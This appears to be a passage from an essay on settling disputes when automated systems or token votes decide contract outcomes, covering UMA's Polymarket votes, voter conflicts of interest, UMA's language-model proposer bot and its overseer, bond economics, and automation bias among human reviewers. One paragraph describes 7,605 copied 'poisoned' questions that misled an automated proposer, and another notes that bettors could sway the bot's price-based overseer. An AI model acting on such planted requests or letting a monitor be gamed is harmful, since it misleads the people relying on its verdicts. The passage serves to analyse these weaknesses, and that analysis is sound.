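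A small share of contracts can involve a lot of money. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counted 230 contracts decided by vote in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading. These rates also don't measure errors, since the Astros market would count as undisputed.

### The suit that went to a vote

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket "Zelenskyy Suit" Market*, which disputes the outcome, reproduces the market's rule. The rule required a photograph or video of him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, as judged by a "consensus of credible reporting", but it didn't define a suit.

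Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that two disputes blocked proposals to resolve the market as "Yes". The token holders finally voted "No". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a menswear expert had said the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, and puts the market's trading volume at $242 million.

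The voters had the same photographs and the same undefined word as the first proposer. They also had a precedent, because UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. UMA takes tokens from voters in the minority, so a voter does best by predicting how the others will vote, and an earlier ruling makes that easier. "No" was defensible because it was consistent with the May ruling, but a trader who read only the rule could not have known that a decision in another market would matter.

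Different judges can give different answers to the same vague question. After the singer Cardi B appeared in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, Kalshi called her performance ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out (Cohen, 2026, *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*). In June, a dispute over the word "permanent" held up a $345 million market on peace with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

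If the escrow parties appeal a verdict on whether 44-knot gusts were "dangerous", a harbour engineer may decide the case instead of a model. The appeal makes "dangerous" more precise only if the engineer gives a reason and the parties add the case to their table for future storms.

### Voters who have bet on the answer

UMA lets people vote on markets in which they have bet. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that at least 60% of active voters over the previous year could be linked to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest accounts usually cast more than half of the votes.

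James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a few traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame.

Barron's (2026) found conflicts more often. In a random sample of 50 markets decided by vote over four months, 36 had voters with active bets, and all of those voters voted for the side they had bet on. The two investigations covered different periods and may have linked accounts differently, which could explain the gap between 20% and 72%.

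Somebody who sincerely believes the answer is "Yes" will both bet and vote that way, so voting for one's own side doesn't prove dishonesty. One voter with such bets told the Journal that voters without money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute. That is a problem, but UMA could pay disinterested voters for their time rather than rely on those who have bet.

UMA argues that its penalties make manipulation irrational. Someone who votes wrongly loses 0.1% of their stake, which UMA puts at about $2,800 for a holder of two million tokens, but a $10,000 bet would outweigh that. UMA's better argument is that deciding a vote alone takes about 15 million tokens, and the largest active voter had 2.07 million when UMA made this argument in 2025. The price of the attackers' own tokens would also probably collapse, and withdrawing a stake takes a week. These obstacles apply mainly to a takeover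 that everybody recognises as fraud. On a vague question such as the suit, interested voters can push for a defensible answer without damaging the token much.

The escrow should exclude anyone with a financial stake in the verdict from hearing an appeal. The buyer and supplier can name two or three possible reviewers when they sign and have code choose one at random.

### Systems where a model proposes

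UMA has built a language-model proposer called the Optimistic Truth Bot. The bot sends price and sports questions to a program that queries official data, and other questions to a search service (UMA, 2025). Another component, the overseer, checks the answer and can send it back. In mid-2025 the bot ran only alongside human proposers and put no money at risk.

UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that the bot was about 95% accurate excluding premature and ambiguous cases, and about 78% accurate overall. The overall figure matters more here because a challenge system exists largely for the cases that the first figure excludes. UMA also reports that, over three months in 2025, experienced human proposers were right 99.7% of the time and other human proposers 85.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bot because people choose which questions to answer and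 when.

Polymarket then began to restrict many markets to proposers with good records. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. UMA doesn't show how much of the drop came from a change in the mix of markets, but improving the first answer looks like an easier remedy than hearing more appeals.

The bot's overseer rejects any answer if market prices give the opposite outcome at least an 85% chance. This rule would probably have stopped the Astros error, but it also lets bettors influence the verdict. Prices can also strongly favor the wrong outcome. In the shutdown market, the odds on the losing date reached 97%.

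Automated proposers can also answer fake questions by mistake. In August 2026 somebody copied 7,605 Polymarket questions almost exactly but gave at least some of the copies a challenge period of 31.7 years. *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing 86 poisoned requests* is an appeal by the operator of an automated proposer that answered 88 of the copies correctly and had its bonds locked. The operator recovered part of the money by disputing 86 of its own answers, at a loss of $37,875. An escrow program should check that a claim refers to the actual contract before it assesses the evidence.

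Other designs have models or people hear the appeals. GenLayer, a blockchain built for judgments of this kind, has several computers run language models. One computer proposes a result, the others vote on whether to accept it, and an appeal brings in more computers. Kleros draws human jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and each appeal roughly doubles the number of jurors at the appellant's expense. The random draw makes it harder for a bettor to get onto a particular jury. Adding models to a panel helps less if they make the same mistakes as the others. The nine models discussed earlier shared mistakes in this way, so their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

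Gensyn suggests starting with a cheap model, letting any party pay to escalate to a more expensive one, and keeping a human vote as the last resort. For the escrow, a second model could catch a misread date for a few cents, but a dispute over what "dangerous" means should go straight to a person.

### When a challenge is worth making

Suppose the supplier has to post $1,000 with its claim, and a challenger has to post the same. As at UMA, a successful challenger recovers the bond and receives half of the other side's, or $500. The program now proposes "met" because it has mistaken the port's advance notice for a record of a 14-hour closure. A crane driver with no stake in the contract remembers that the berths reopened at 15:00. If the driver's chance of winning a challenge is q, it pays on average only when:

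q × 500 > (1 − q) × 1,000, so q > 2/3

A challenger who is 60% likely to win would lose $100 on average, so the driver does not challenge and the buyer may lose $50,000. Outsiders will challenge only blatant errors. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process* reports that most disputed proposals at UMA end in the disputer's favour. This fits the prediction, but inexperienced proposers may also explain it.

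Actual terms can be harsher. The bonds in the refund request imply that a disputer risked $750, including a $250 fee, to win $250, and so needed a 75% chance of success to break even.

For the buyer, a successful challenge also saves the $50,000, so challenging is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1.9%. The buyer will therefore dispute almost every "met" verdict, including correct ones. People with little at stake are more likely to challenge too rarely. Someone whose $300 insurance claim is refused would need a 56% chance of winning, and might not have $1,000 to post.

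Outsiders also have to find the errors. If checking a file costs $50 and one verdict in 100 is wrong, a watcher spends about $5,000 to earn each $500 reward. The more accurate the interpreter becomes, the less anyone has to gain from watching it. A watcher could check files with another model for half a cent each, but that model would miss many of the interpreter's errors.

The parties can change the terms:

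| Bond | Reward | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | 67% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 33% |
| $200 | $500 | 29% |
| None, with public funding | $500 | Any |

With a $2,000 reward, a challenger can lose nearly two-thirds of their challenges and still profit. If 65 of 100 challenges fail, reviewing those 65 costs $13,000 and the ten-day delays cost about $9,000 in interest. Preventing a single false trigger saves enough to cover both costs, but the same reward would be wasteful for $100 bets. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes a market where somebody posted 40 proposals, one for each driver in the race. Forty bonds of $750 and 40 matching bonds total $60,000, six times the size of the market.

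A reward larger than the claimant's bond also invites fraud. The supplier could make a hopeless claim and have a friend challenge it. Together they would lose $1,000 and gain $2,000. Even with the smaller rewards on UMA, people have encouraged novices to propose wrong answers and then disputed those answers for profit.

Free appeals remove the barrier for poorer claimants but can be expensive. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the insurer refuses 9,707, only five of them wrongly. If every refused claimant appeals, the reviews cost $1.94 million and prevent $50,000 of losses. A $200 bond covers the cost of reviewing a failed challenge. The insurer can return the bond if the reviewer finds the challenge reasonable, and waive it for claimants who can't afford it.

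### What a reviewer needs

All of this assumes that whoever hears the appeal actually decides it. The reviewer needs enough time. A $200 fee might pay for two hours of a specialist's work, while someone who must finish 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. The reviewer also needs the original port records, because a model's summary may omit the sentence the model misread. And the reviewer must be able to stop the payment without permission from whoever made the original decision. At the NEH, staff knew the grants well, but DOGE overrode their objections.

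Even reviewers with all three may defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced were right on 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The study used test scans rather than patients in a clinic, but the drop is very large, and expertise only partly protected against it.

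The effort required to disagree also affects reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, but those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If an escrow reviewer can approve a payment with one click but has to write two pages to stop it, some false triggers will get through just because stopping them takes more work. Both decisions should require the same short written explanation.

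An insurer can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing files with deliberately wrong verdicts into their work. If a reviewer approves 12 of 20 such files, the expected loss on a wrong $50,000 payment is still $30,000 after review. The insurer can't detect inattention from a low reversal rate on ordinary files, because that could equally mean that the interpreter is usually right.
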